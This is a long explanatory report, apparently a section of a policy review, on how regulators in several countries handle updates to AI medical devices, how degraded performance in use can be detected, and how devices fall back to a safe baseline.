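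Comparing each update with the last registered version protects against bio-creep, because the manufacturer has to go back to the regulator once small losses add up to a significant one.

The weakness is that statistical significance depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the change. Suppose a detector's measured sensitivity falls from 87% to 80%, with each version tested on a separate group of patients who have the disease. The fall is statistically significant at the usual 5% level with 400 patients in each group, but not with 100. Running both versions on the same scans would usually detect smaller losses, but a manufacturer could still make a harmful update look minor by testing it on too few patients. A safer rule would require the manufacturer to show that any loss is smaller than a stated margin, so a small test would count against the update.

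The rule also requires review whenever retraining significantly changes a model's performance, whether for better or worse. Updates that make no measurable difference do not need review. Reviewing improvements may be worthwhile, since a higher average score can hide harm to some patients, but it means the most useful updates take the longest to reach patients.

Registering medium- or high-risk software in China usually takes about 18 months without a clinical trial and 36 months or more with one, according to *Regulatory Frameworks for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software in China* (Han, Ceross and Bergmann, 2024). Updating a registered device may take less time. Software that marks a lesion and gives a clear diagnostic prompt falls in the highest risk class.

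China also has a promising way to address test data becoming less reliable with repeated use. Liu and Yu describe certified "assessment datasets" that an independent laboratory uses to test devices and that manufacturers cannot access. The laboratory can test several products for the same disease on the same dataset, which makes their results easier to compare. The NMPA does not require manufacturers to use these datasets, and most published review summaries do not record whether they did.

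Liu and Yu contrast China's system with the FDA's change control plans and describe no Chinese equivalent. They conclude that online learning would very probably count as a major change and require a new submission. A device that changed every night could not go through a review each time, so the update rules would prevent continuous learning even without the explicit ban.

### Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom

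In September 2020, Japan introduced IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), a scheme for planned improvements to medical devices in general. Outside the scheme, a manufacturer needs further approval to change an approved device unless the change is minor. Under IDATEN, the authorities review and confirm a plan of future changes, and the manufacturer then notifies them before making each one.

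That notice is an important difference from the American system, in which a manufacturer can release a planned update without a new submission. Japanese regulators have a record of each version before it reaches patients, although they do not repeat the full review. The notice also makes IDATEN a poor fit for devices that learn continuously, because the manufacturer would have to file one each time the device changed.

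In Canada, the manufacturer of a device in one of the two highest risk classes needs an amended licence before selling a version with a significant change. The regulations define a significant change as one that could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness. Health Canada's guidance on machine-learning devices, published in February 2025, allows a manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in its application, with the same three parts as an American plan.

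Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and are based on directives that the EU has since replaced. A manufacturer must tell its approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, about substantial changes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a work programme on AI devices, including a project on adaptive algorithms named after the ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one. The agency supports change control plans, but Britain had not written them into its device regulations by the end of 2025. Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, so how an update reaches British patients often depends on a notified body in the EU.

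The MHRA, Health Canada and the FDA published five guiding principles for change control plans in October 2023. A plan should be limited to specific changes within the device's intended use, and the risk of each change should determine how much scrutiny it gets. Manufacturers should support the plan with evidence, be open with users about it, and keep monitoring the device throughout its life. The first principle also calls for a way to stop or reverse a change that fails its performance criteria. This comes close to requiring rollback, but the principles are not binding and set no error rates or sample sizes.

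### One update under three sets of rules

Suppose a company sells the same embolism detector in the United States, the EU and China. It retrains the existing neural network on images from newer CT scanners. Sensitivity rises from 87% to 92%, a statistically significant improvement, and specificity stays the same.

In the United States, the company can release the new version at once if its approved plan covers this retraining and the results meet the plan's criteria. Without a plan, it has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A five-point improvement in sensitivity plausibly could, in which case the company would need a new 510(k).

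In the EU, the company needs its notified body's approval for the update because it affects performance. From August 2028, the company may avoid a separate reassessment under the AI Act if it described the retraining at the first assessment. It would still need the notified body's approval unless the EU had adopted the proposal to allow pre-agreed plans for updates under device law and the company had agreed a plan that covered this one.

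In China, the company must submit the update for review, even though it improves the detector, because performance differs significantly from that of the registered version.

Regulators would treat other updates to the same detector differently. The table applies if the company has an approved plan in the United States, and it shows the EU rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Update | United States | European Union | China |
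|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a significant improvement | Free if the plan covers it | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| Retraining with no significant difference | Free if the plan covers it or the change is minor | Reviewed if it could affect safety or performance | Free |
| New type of neural network, same measured performance | Free only if the plan covers it | Probably reviewed | Normally reviewed |
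| Nightly learning in each hospital | Possible under a plan, but the evidence needed is unclear | Not barred, but no practical route without prior approval of the learning procedure | Barred |

China is the most permissive of the three for the second update, because the company can release it without an approved plan or a notified body's agreement. It is stricter than the United States for the third update, because a new type of network normally needs review however well it performs.

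A company that wants one version worldwide must wait for the slowest regulator. If it releases each version as soon as local rules allow, American hospitals may use this year's detector while Chinese hospitals use one from two years ago. Results from one country would then be weaker evidence of how the detector performs in another, and the company would have to track which earlier version each hospital could go back to.

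## How would anyone notice that a device in use has become worse?

To notice that a device has become worse, someone has to compare its recent results with earlier ones. Manufacturers and hospitals can monitor the device's inputs and outputs, how often clinicians agree with it, and what happens to patients. Patient outcomes matter most but take the longest to learn, so a good monitoring programme also needs quicker signals.

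### From fast signals to slow ones

Software can check inputs as soon as they arrive. For the embolism detector, it might compare this week's image noise, scanner settings and patient ages with those in the manufacturer's test data. This doesn't require knowing the patients' diagnoses, so it can give a warning on the day a hospital replaces its scanner. But the warning is a false alarm if the detector reads the new images as well as the old ones. Input checks can also miss a change in what the data mean. If a hospital starts giving many patients a drug that slows the heart, their heart rates may all look normal, but a normal rate is now less reassuring than before.

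Monitoring outputs is nearly as fast. If the detector usually flags 8% of scans and starts flagging 14%, something has changed, but the rate alone doesn't show whether there are more clots or more false alarms. The rate can also stay level while the detector gets worse, if new false alarms offset newly missed clots.

Agreement with clinicians comes closer to measuring accuracy. The hospital can compare the detector's result with the radiologist's report, which is usually ready within hours or days. However, the radiologist has often already seen the detector's result. If radiologists come to rely on the detector and overlook the clots it misses, agreement rises while care gets worse. A hospital can partly avoid this by having radiologists read a random sample of scans before they see the detector's output, though this takes time and delays any help the detector would have given.

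Patient outcomes show whether anyone came to harm, but not necessarily why. A patient with a missed clot may go to a different hospital weeks later. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, but someone first has to suspect the device. One missed clot looks like an ordinary diagnostic error, and people would notice a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% only if they counted the misses.

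A hospital that measures a tool's performance may find it worse than the developer reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated a tool already used at hundreds of US hospitals. Across 38,455 hospital stays at one medical centre, its area under the curve was 0.63, whereas the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The tool raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study can't show whether the tool had deteriorated or had never worked as well at this centre, because monitoring needs a local baseline as well as later data, and nobody had measured the tool there in the same way at the start.

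### Late outcomes, and outcomes the device has changed

Some software flags spots on the lung as possible cancers. Doctors can confirm a cancer by biopsy within weeks, but they may need a year or two of repeat scans to be confident that a spot is harmless. If the manufacturer retrains the software every year, the full results for one version arrive after the next has replaced it.

Early results are also a biased sample. Suppose that a device flags spots in 100 patients, 40 of whom have cancer. After three months, doctors have confirmed 30 of the cancers but ruled out cancer in only ten of the other 60 patients. Cancers make up 75% of the 40 settled cases, but only 40% of all 100. If the manufacturer compared these three-month results with last year's complete ones, it would see an improvement that had not happened. It should compare groups of patients after the same length of follow-up.

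Waiting for the outcome doesn't help if the device has changed it. Suppose an intensive care monitor warns of dangerously low blood pressure in 100 patients, and 60 of them would have developed it without treatment. Staff respond to the warnings and prevent 40 of those cases. The records then show only 20 cases, so the monitor appears to have been right 20% of the time instead of 60%. If staff later ignore the warnings, more patients will come to harm and the monitor will seem to have become more accurate.

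One response is to judge the monitor only on untreated patients, but these are mostly the patients it rated as low risk. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this test can still be valid if the analyst compares predictions with outcomes among patients who have similar characteristics and predicted risks. This requires that treatment decisions don't depend on unrecorded signs of risk, or at least that any resulting bias stays constant over time. In the paper's simulations, too much trust in a model could delay the discovery that it had got worse, because when clinicians treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain to test it on.

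### An alarm rule, step by step

Even with prompt and accurate outcomes, someone has to decide how many errors are too many. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to detect faulty production. Suppose the embolism detector missed 10% of clots in testing, and the manufacturer wants to know quickly if the rate doubles to 20%. It could keep a running total as follows:

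1. Start the total at zero.
2. For each clot that doctors confirm, add 6 points if the detector missed it and subtract 1 point if the detector found it.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, such as 30.

The points for each result depend on how likely it is at a 20% miss rate compared with a 10% rate. A miss is twice as likely at 20%, while a find is only slightly less likely. On a logarithmic scale these differences are ln(0.20/0.10) ≈ 0.69 and ln(0.80/0.90) ≈ −0.12, so a miss counts for about six times as much as a find. At a 10% miss rate the total would fall by an average of 0.3 points per clot (0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.3), so it keeps returning to zero. At 20% it rises by an average of 0.4 points per clot (0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4). Resetting negative totals to zero prevents years of good results from hiding a recent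 decline.

The threshold sets the balance between delay and false alarms. The averages below come from solving the equations for this rule, assuming that each clot is independent and that the total is at zero when performance falls.

| Threshold | Confirmed clots between false alarms | Confirmed clots before a doubled miss rate raises an alarm | Extra missed clots in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
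| 20 | 250 | 37 | 4 |
| 25 | 490 | 49 | 5 |
| 30 | 920 | 61 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 cuts false alarms by almost three-quarters, but detection takes about two-thirds longer. A group of hospitals that confirms five clots a week would wait about 12 weeks for an alarm with the higher threshold and seven weeks with the lower one. With the lower threshold, each group would get a false alarm about once a year, so a manufacturer with 50 such groups would have to investigate roughly one a week. A single hospital that confirms one clot a week would take over a year to detect the change with the higher threshold. Any delay in confirming diagnoses adds to these detection times.

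Pooling data from many hospitals speeds up detection only if the hospitals share the problem. If the miss rate doubles on a new scanner that handles a fifth of the patients, the overall rate rises only to 12%. At that rate the total still falls by an average of 0.16 points per clot, so an alarm would come mostly by chance. The manufacturer could keep a separate total for each type of scanner, but each total would grow more slowly and add its own false alarms.

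An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, and someone still has to decide whether to retrain the device, restrict its use or return it to its baseline function.

### The FDA's 2025 request for comment

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for practical advice on measuring how AI devices perform in use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists topics including performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and triggers for reassessing a device. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports that the agency particularly wanted strategies to detect, assess and mitigate changes in performance over time. The request imposed no duties and was open for comment until 1 December.

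The American Hospital Association (AHA) replied that existing device rules do not yet fully account for bias, drift and hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, but it warned against "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" monitoring. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the association thought monitoring low-risk or short-term tools could divert attention from those that directly affect diagnosis or treatment. The association also noted that hospitals have unequal infrastructure and staffing.

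*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a proposal from the same month as the request, likewise recommends concentrating on devices that have unpredictable outputs and could cause meaningful harm. Other devices would rely on existing safety processes. This would save effort, but the choice of devices depends heavily on how "unpredictable" is defined. A locked embolism detector is predictable in one sense, but drift can still make it miss more clots.

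### Monitoring generative AI devices

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, makes monitoring harder because there may be no single correct output to check against. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. According to the FDA's web page, it also does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to adopt the approaches it discusses.

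The paper describes three kinds of monitoring, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises:

- The manufacturer periodically repeats benchmark tests and compares the scores with thresholds set in advance.
- Clinicians periodically review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- The manufacturer looks for falling performance caused by changes in the patients, the data environment or parts of the underlying model.

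A device would be tested on the benchmarks before approval. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA approval, lists ten areas the benchmarks could cover. These include recognising emergencies, staying within the device's intended role, giving consistent answers to rephrased questions and performing equally well for different groups of patients. The scores at approval would be the baseline for judging later versions.

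Repeating a fixed benchmark is a good way to detect changes in the device but can't detect changes in the patients, because the questions stay the same. If a health chatbot's users start asking about a new drug, its benchmark score will stay the same however badly it answers them. Public benchmarks have another weakness, acknowledged by the FDA, in that a model may have seen the questions during training.

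Clinicians can review the conversations that people actually have, but small samples miss rare errors. If one conversation in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, reviewers who read 300 at random have only about a 26% chance of seeing even one such case. They would do better to also read conversations that the software or a user has marked as suspicious. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, members proposed regular internal checks of chat transcripts, a way to report errors to manufacturers and a shared database of those errors, according to RAPS's *Generative AI*.

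The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency cautions those systems would need evaluation too. Such a system could read every conversation, but if it relies on a similar model, it may miss the same problems the device misses.

There is little experience to draw on. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics says that UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025, includes a language model that works under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ only in what they count as generative AI, since Innolitics also says that UpDoc's conversation is built around a fixed medical protocol.

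### Less certainty before approval, more checking afterwards

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it might "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after release. The agency reasons that nobody can test an open-ended device on everything users might ask.

Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before approval measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use and can find failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy's representative proposed this trade at the 2024 committee meeting, with software that would test the device on synthetic cases every night. Innolitics sells help with such testing and so has an interest in the outcome, but it is right about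 the limits of a single early study. The sepsis tool's developer had reported good results, and researchers discovered the problem only by measuring the tool in use.

However, monitoring finds harm only after it has begun. In the CUSUM example, the detector missed about four extra clots before the alarm, even at the most sensitive threshold. That might be acceptable if the device brings large benefits and a radiologist still reads each scan. It is harder to justify when an error can kill and nobody checks the output, or when the outcome takes years to appear. Monitoring may also never produce an answer if hospitals don't send their data, whereas a study before approval produces one by a known date. The trade therefore seems most reasonable for devices whose errors become visible quickly and cause limited harm. Before approval, the manufacturer should also have to show what size of problem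 its monitoring would detect and how soon.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would make the exchange in practice. Earlier guidance already allowed data collected after approval to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option. She also thinks that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. Under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but drift can occur without one.

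### When the supplier changes the model

Many generative AI devices use a foundation model, a general-purpose system that another company develops and often runs on its own servers. Suppose a manufacturer uses one to build a chatbot that advises patients after surgery. The supplier then updates the model to make its answers shorter, and the chatbot stops mentioning a warning sign of infection. The manufacturer made no change itself and may not know about the update or its effect.

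This exposes a gap in the usual rules for changes, which assume that the manufacturer decides when to make one. An approved change control plan can't close the gap alone. Manufacturers may find it hard to specify generative AI changes in advance, as Hall Render points out, and here they control neither the content nor the timing. The FDA is asking how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such updates. It is considering responses that range from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

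Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA seeks comment on contracts and technical controls. Manufacturers could use both. A contract can require the model's supplier to announce updates and keep a named version available, so that the manufacturer can test a new version before switching. The manufacturer can also check on the supplier by putting the same questions to the model every night, repeating each one several times because the model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. The contract matters more, because a nightly test can reveal an unannounced update only after patients have started using it. A small device company may have little power to get such terms from a large supplier, and it will still have to move to a newer model if the supplier withdraws the old one.

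The FDA also raises the possibility of a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The supplier of a foundation model would give the FDA confidential information about it, such as its architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, device manufacturers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. In MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the way a maker of gel capsules can tell the FDA what they contain without telling the drug company that uses them.

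A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the device manufacturer would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. The file could help reviewers understand a model at the time of approval, but it would do less for monitoring, because the manufacturer has to detect a harmful update and confidential information held by the FDA doesn't help it do so. A binding promise to notify manufacturers would help, but the FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

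### Who should do the monitoring?

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is over who should be responsible for a device's performance. The agency had asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others should divide the monitoring.

Groups representing healthcare providers want the companies that make the tools to bear the responsibility, arguing that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools, Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). The American Hospital Association filed its own recommendations on 19 October, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). The association's letter on the 2025 request had already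 mentioned the burden that monitoring places on hospitals.

Business groups worry more about the burden of regulation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, suppliers of foundation models and healthcare systems, warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber supports judging risk by a device's independence and the consequences of its errors, the two axes of the FDA's proposed risk grid. But it wants requirements, including controls after release, to rise gradually with risk. It argues that if a small difference in classification brings much heavier duties, companies will design products to stay just below the threshold. It also wants the FDA to test performance at specific tasks instead of general "competency",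 a term that could suggest a system has human-like abilities.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because current standards are "looser than they should be". She thinks vendors should be responsible for keeping their products working well, which in her experience they don't always do, and hospitals should be responsible for vetting the tools and using them properly.

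Her division of duties is more practical than leaving monitoring to either side alone. The manufacturer knows when it has changed the software and can combine results from many hospitals, but it usually can't see what later happened to a patient. The hospital has those records, but may have too few cases to notice a decline for a year or more. A workable rule could make the manufacturer responsible for analysing the data and raising the alarm, and require hospitals to supply a small, standard set of outcomes. Small hospitals might need payment or technical help to do this. Without it, the data would come mainly from large medical centres and miss problems elsewhere.

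Any such rule may be years away. Covington notes that key guidance on earlier AI devices came only years after the 2019 discussion paper. Until a rule exists, the FDA can ask for monitoring device by device when it reviews an application or a change control plan.

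## How does a device return to its baseline function?

A device returns to its baseline function in five steps: it detects a fault, uses a rule to decide whether to switch, changes to the baseline, alerts the user, and resumes adapting only under set conditions. The manufacturer has to specify and test every step, because the return can fail even when the baseline itself is sound. A pump with a safe preset rate can still harm its wearer if it takes an hour to detect a failed sensor, or if it resumes automatic dosing without accounting for an injection the wearer took in the meantime.

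### The closed-loop standard and guidance

The most detailed official recommendations concern closed-loop devices, whether or not they learn. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers these devices in standard IEC 60601-1-10. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) sets requirements for developing controllers that adjust a patient's blood glucose, temperature or another bodily variable. Its scope explicitly includes adaptive controllers and neural networks. The word "shall" marks what a manufacturer must do to comply with the standard, but the standard is not itself a law. A second edition is under development, according to ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*.

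The FDA's September 2023 guidance on the same devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, is not binding either. It recommends that manufacturers follow the standard or an equivalent method. It takes its definition of a fallback mode from clause 3.11 of the standard, which defines it as the mode or state a device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault". Only the automatic control has to stop, and treatment can continue at a fixed dose. A device that slowly gets worse without detecting a fault would never enter this mode.

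The guidance also defines entrance and exit criteria. Entrance criteria are the information about the patient, the device and the surroundings that the device needs before an automatic mode begins. Exit criteria are the information the device gives the user when that mode ends, such as how much drug the patient has received. Defined this way, the criteria amount to a handover report. Elsewhere, the guidance uses "entrance and exit criteria" to mean the rules for switching between modes, and recommends that manufacturers define those rules for each mode and show them to the user. A manufacturer needs both the handover report and the switching rules.

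The guidance "is not intended to provide specific recommendations" on machine learning. The FDA asks manufacturers to use its pre-application feedback procedure to discuss the design and testing of controllers that use machine learning. The application should still describe the model, how the manufacturer trained it and how well the patients in the data represent the intended users. But the guidance does not answer the questions that matter most for a learning device, such as which learned settings it should keep after a fault. It also warns that implants such as brain stimulators may raise further issues outside its scope.

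### Detecting a fault and deciding to switch

The manufacturer has to specify which signals the device checks to detect a fault, what values count as a fault, and how quickly the device must respond. A disconnected sensor or a lost radio link is easy to detect. A sensor whose calibration has drifted is harder to detect because it keeps sending plausible readings. Another warning sign, according to the FDA, is that a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without bringing the patient to the target.

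Closed-loop control can also hide a patient's decline. If a device keeps raising a drug dose to hold a worsening patient's blood pressure steady, the ordinary pressure alarm won't sound. The device should therefore track the dose as well as the pressure.

Faulty learning is harder to detect than a broken part, since the sensor and pump may both work while the model has learned the wrong response. One possible test compares each glucose reading with the model's prediction and treats a growing error as a fault. Slower losses of performance may show up only in the statistical alarms used to monitor many patients.

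The decision rule sets how bad a fault must be, and how long it must last, before the device switches to baseline. Suppose a glucose sensor reports every five minutes. A pump that switched after one missed reading would often interrupt automatic dosing, mostly for trivial gaps. If it waited 20 minutes, a wearer's glucose could fall by 40 mg/dl before the switch, at a rate of 2 mg/dl a minute. The rule for resuming automatic dosing should be stricter than the rule for stopping it, or a weak radio signal could make the device alternate between modes all night.

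Manufacturers can test both steps by deliberately creating faults. The FDA describes entirely virtual tests and tests in which the real device treats a computer model of a patient. Either method can reproduce a dangerous sensor failure thousands of times without hurting anyone, though the results depend on how accurate the patient model is. The manufacturer should report how many faults the device missed, how long it took to detect the others and how often it switched to baseline unnecessarily.

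### Changing over to the baseline

The manufacturer has to specify how fast the device switches to its baseline, what the first dose under the baseline will be, and what happens to a dose already in progress. The FDA recommends that switching between control algorithms not disrupt treatment.

A gradual transition to baseline often helps. In *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that received a series of intermediate targets, because correcting blood pressure too fast can injure the patient. Their controller is an early prototype and not a fallback design, but a device could use similar intermediate targets to return to its baseline.

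Gradual change also prolongs a faulty output. A stimulator that goes from 4 milliamps to a baseline of 2 at 0.1 milliamps per second takes 20 seconds to get there. That may be fine when the adaptive setting has only stopped helping, but not when it is causing pain. A manufacturer may therefore need a slow transition for lost performance and an immediate cut for dangerous output.

Tests of the return to baseline should start from dangerous conditions as well as stable ones. A preset insulin rate that is safe when the wearer's glucose is stable may be unsafe ten minutes after the adaptive controller has given too large a dose.

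### Alerting the user

The FDA recommends that a device entering a fallback mode show the user why it switched, which mode it is in and how to intervene. In the FDA's example, a drug pump whose sensor has come loose continues at a predetermined level and alerts the user. It also displays the amount of drug already given, the history of vital signs and how to fix the problem. The fallback mode should not stop the user from taking over treatment safely.

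People may respond badly to an alert because the automation usually works. The guidance lists complacency, too much trust in automated information, reduced awareness of the patient's state and loss of skill. A nurse who has not adjusted a ventilator by hand for a year may hesitate when the device hands over control. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers consider reaction time, access to the controls and training, and suggests that trainees may need to experience failures in practice sessions.

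If safety depends on a person stepping in, the manufacturer should show through user testing that this protection is adequate. These tests also determine how long the baseline must stay safe without help. If some wearers take 30 minutes to wake and respond to an alarm, a baseline that is safe for only ten minutes is not good enough. The FDA also recommends using clinical studies to record what users do when fallback occurs, because some errors appear only in real use.

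### Resuming adaptation

Automatic treatment is not always safe to resume as soon as the sensor signal returns. Someone may have treated the patient by hand in the meantime, so the FDA recommends that the device prompt the user to enter that treatment before automatic control resumes. Otherwise a pump could give a correction dose on top of an injection it has no record of.

The controller's internal record can cause trouble too. The controller that Sriram and colleagues built bases its output partly on the current gap between blood pressure and its target, and partly on the gap accumulated over time. Their simulation multiplies the current gap by 0.3 and the accumulated gap by 0.014. Suppose the drug line comes loose for 60 seconds while pressure stays 10 mmHg too low:

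contribution of the current gap = 0.3 × 10 = 3

contribution of the accumulated gap = 0.014 × 10 × 60 = 8.4

If the controller kept accumulating the pressure gap during the fault, it would resume with a much larger output than the current gap requires, and pressure could overshoot. The manufacturer can prevent this by freezing or resetting the accumulated value when the device switches over.

A learning device also has to avoid learning from the fault. *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), Beta Bionics' clinician guide to its insulin system, describes one safeguard. At its usual glucose target, the iLet updates its meal doses only if glucose was 200 mg/dl or lower both at the start of the meal and four hours later. Higher readings could mean that the tube under the skin had failed and the wearer never received the insulin on which the update would be based.

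A device can reasonably resume automatically after a brief loss of signal. But if the learned settings themselves caused the problem, resuming with them would bring it back, so a person should review them first. The reviewer will need a record of what happened, and the FDA recommends that devices log each switch of mode, along with the user's inputs and other information needed to find the cause.

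### The possible baselines

"Baseline" can refer to several quite different things, and each suits different faults.

| Baseline | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Factory settings | An insulin system's starting doses, based on body weight | They are not fitted to the patient |
| Last settings a clinician approved | A pump's programmed background rate | They may be out of date |
| Previous software version | Last year's embolism detector | It may not suit current patients or scanners |
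| Manual control | A nurse sets the drug dose | A trained person must be available |
| Off | The detector gives no results | The patient loses the benefit of the device |

Restoring factory or clinician-approved settings helps when the device has learned bad values, but not when the fault is in the software that uses them, because the faulty code would still be running. A software fault requires separate software, an earlier version of the same software, manual control or a shutdown.

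Switching off may be an acceptable baseline for an embolism detector, but it is dangerous for an insulin pump unless the wearer has another supply of insulin. Some devices may need a sequence of baselines, such as clinician-approved settings first and manual control if those fail.

### Immediate fallback and later rollback

A fallback mode needs a baseline that is stored in the device and ready to run. Rollback is slower because the manufacturer first has to establish that a release is at fault and then get the earlier version back to users. A device can use both. If an update made the embolism detector miss clots on one type of scanner, hospitals could immediately switch the detector off for those scanners, and the manufacturer could reinstate the old version days later.

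Rollback needs its own tests because the old software may not be able to read settings saved by the new version or work with a newer sensor. It may also bring back a security flaw that the update fixed. If the device learns from its user, the manufacturer has to choose between restoring the settings from before the update, which may be out of date, and keeping the current ones, which the faulty version may have corrupted.

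US rules do not settle these matters even for insulin systems. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires an update method that ensures the safety and performance of insulin-dosing software, but it does not mention returning to an earlier version.

### Hard limits and a second controller

A hard limit restricts what the device can deliver, whatever the adaptive software calculates. The FDA suggests limiting the dose, how fast it changes and the total over time, including drug that the body has not yet responded to. For example, an anaesthesia machine should never deliver less than 21% oxygen.

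A limit protects only against the kind of error it was designed for. According to Beta Bionics, the iLet can give at most 3 units of background and correction insulin in any five-minute step when the sensor is working. This limits the harm from one false reading, but 12 such steps would total 36 units in an hour, roughly what many adults weighing 60 kg use in a day. The iLet also accounts for insulin still active in the body, which should prevent such a sequence, but this protection depends on the sensor and on an estimate of the active insulin.

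Limits can also hide a bad model. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Fuzzing the brain*, studied models that turn camera images into electrical stimulation for artificial vision. They note that built-in safeguards typically reduce or drop unsafe stimulation, which protects the user but obscures the fact that the model asked for it. Their test program repeatedly rotates, blurs or otherwise alters images and checks the model's raw output against limits such as these:

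charge on one electrode = pulse duration × current ≤ safe charge

total current = sum of the currents on all electrodes ≤ safe total

The program keeps altered images that produce new kinds of output and alters them further. It found unsafe patterns that conventional testing was not effective at finding. The work covers models for visual implants, but Downing and colleagues argue that the method would suit other stimulators. A manufacturer could also count how often the limits take effect during use, since a model that repeatedly reaches them may need to return to its baseline.

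A more ambitious design pairs the learning controller with a simple, verified one, which engineers call a Simplex architecture. The learning controller normally runs the treatment. A monitor checks each of its commands and switches to the simple controller if a command could put the patient in a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

Timing is critical for drugs that cannot be removed from the body once delivered. Suppose a wearer's glucose is 120 mg/dL, each extra unit of insulin lowers it by 50, and 70 is the lowest acceptable level. One extra unit would lower glucose to that limit. If the learning controller delivers three extra units, the simple controller can suspend background insulin, but this may not offset the excess in time. The monitor therefore has to block the dose before the pump delivers it.

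The FDA briefly mentions "supervisory layers" that control how a device moves between modes, but doesn't explain how to build or verify them. The monitor needs as much testing as the simple controller, because the fallback depends on both working correctly. If both controllers rely on the same sensor, a false reading can cause errors in both.

### Insulin delivery without a glucose sensor

US rules already require some medical devices to respond safely when they lose a connection. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), a pump that takes commands from separate dosing software must keep treatment safe if it loses contact with that software. The rule gives the example of returning to a "pre-programmed, safe drug delivery rate", but other measures may also satisfy it. The manufacturer must show that the pump correctly handles events such as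 a blocked tube during and after the interruption. The FDA has a similar requirement for dosing software that loses contact with connected devices, including the glucose sensor.

Manufacturers have chosen different baselines. A July comparison by ADCES (2026), a US association of diabetes educators, describes what five systems do when sensor readings stop.

| System | Background insulin without readings | Return to full automation |
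|---|---|---|
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Programmed rate, after at least 20 minutes without data | Automatic when readings return |
| twiist | Programmed rate, within 30 minutes | Automatic when readings return |
| Omnipod 5 | Rate set by the algorithm, no longer adjusted for glucose | Automatic when readings return |
| MiniMed 780G | Rate set by the algorithm, then the programmed rate if the user enters no blood glucose value in time | After a switch to the programmed rate, the user must enter a value |
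| iLet | Doses learned while the sensor worked, for up to 72 hours | When the sensor reconnects |

The t:slim goes back to a background rate programmed into the pump, whereas the iLet has no programmed rate and no manual mode. The iLet stores a background dose for each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day, and when readings stop it uses doses saved over the last seven days of sensor data. Beta Bionics calls this BG-run mode, after the blood glucose (BG) values the wearer measures with a meter and enters.

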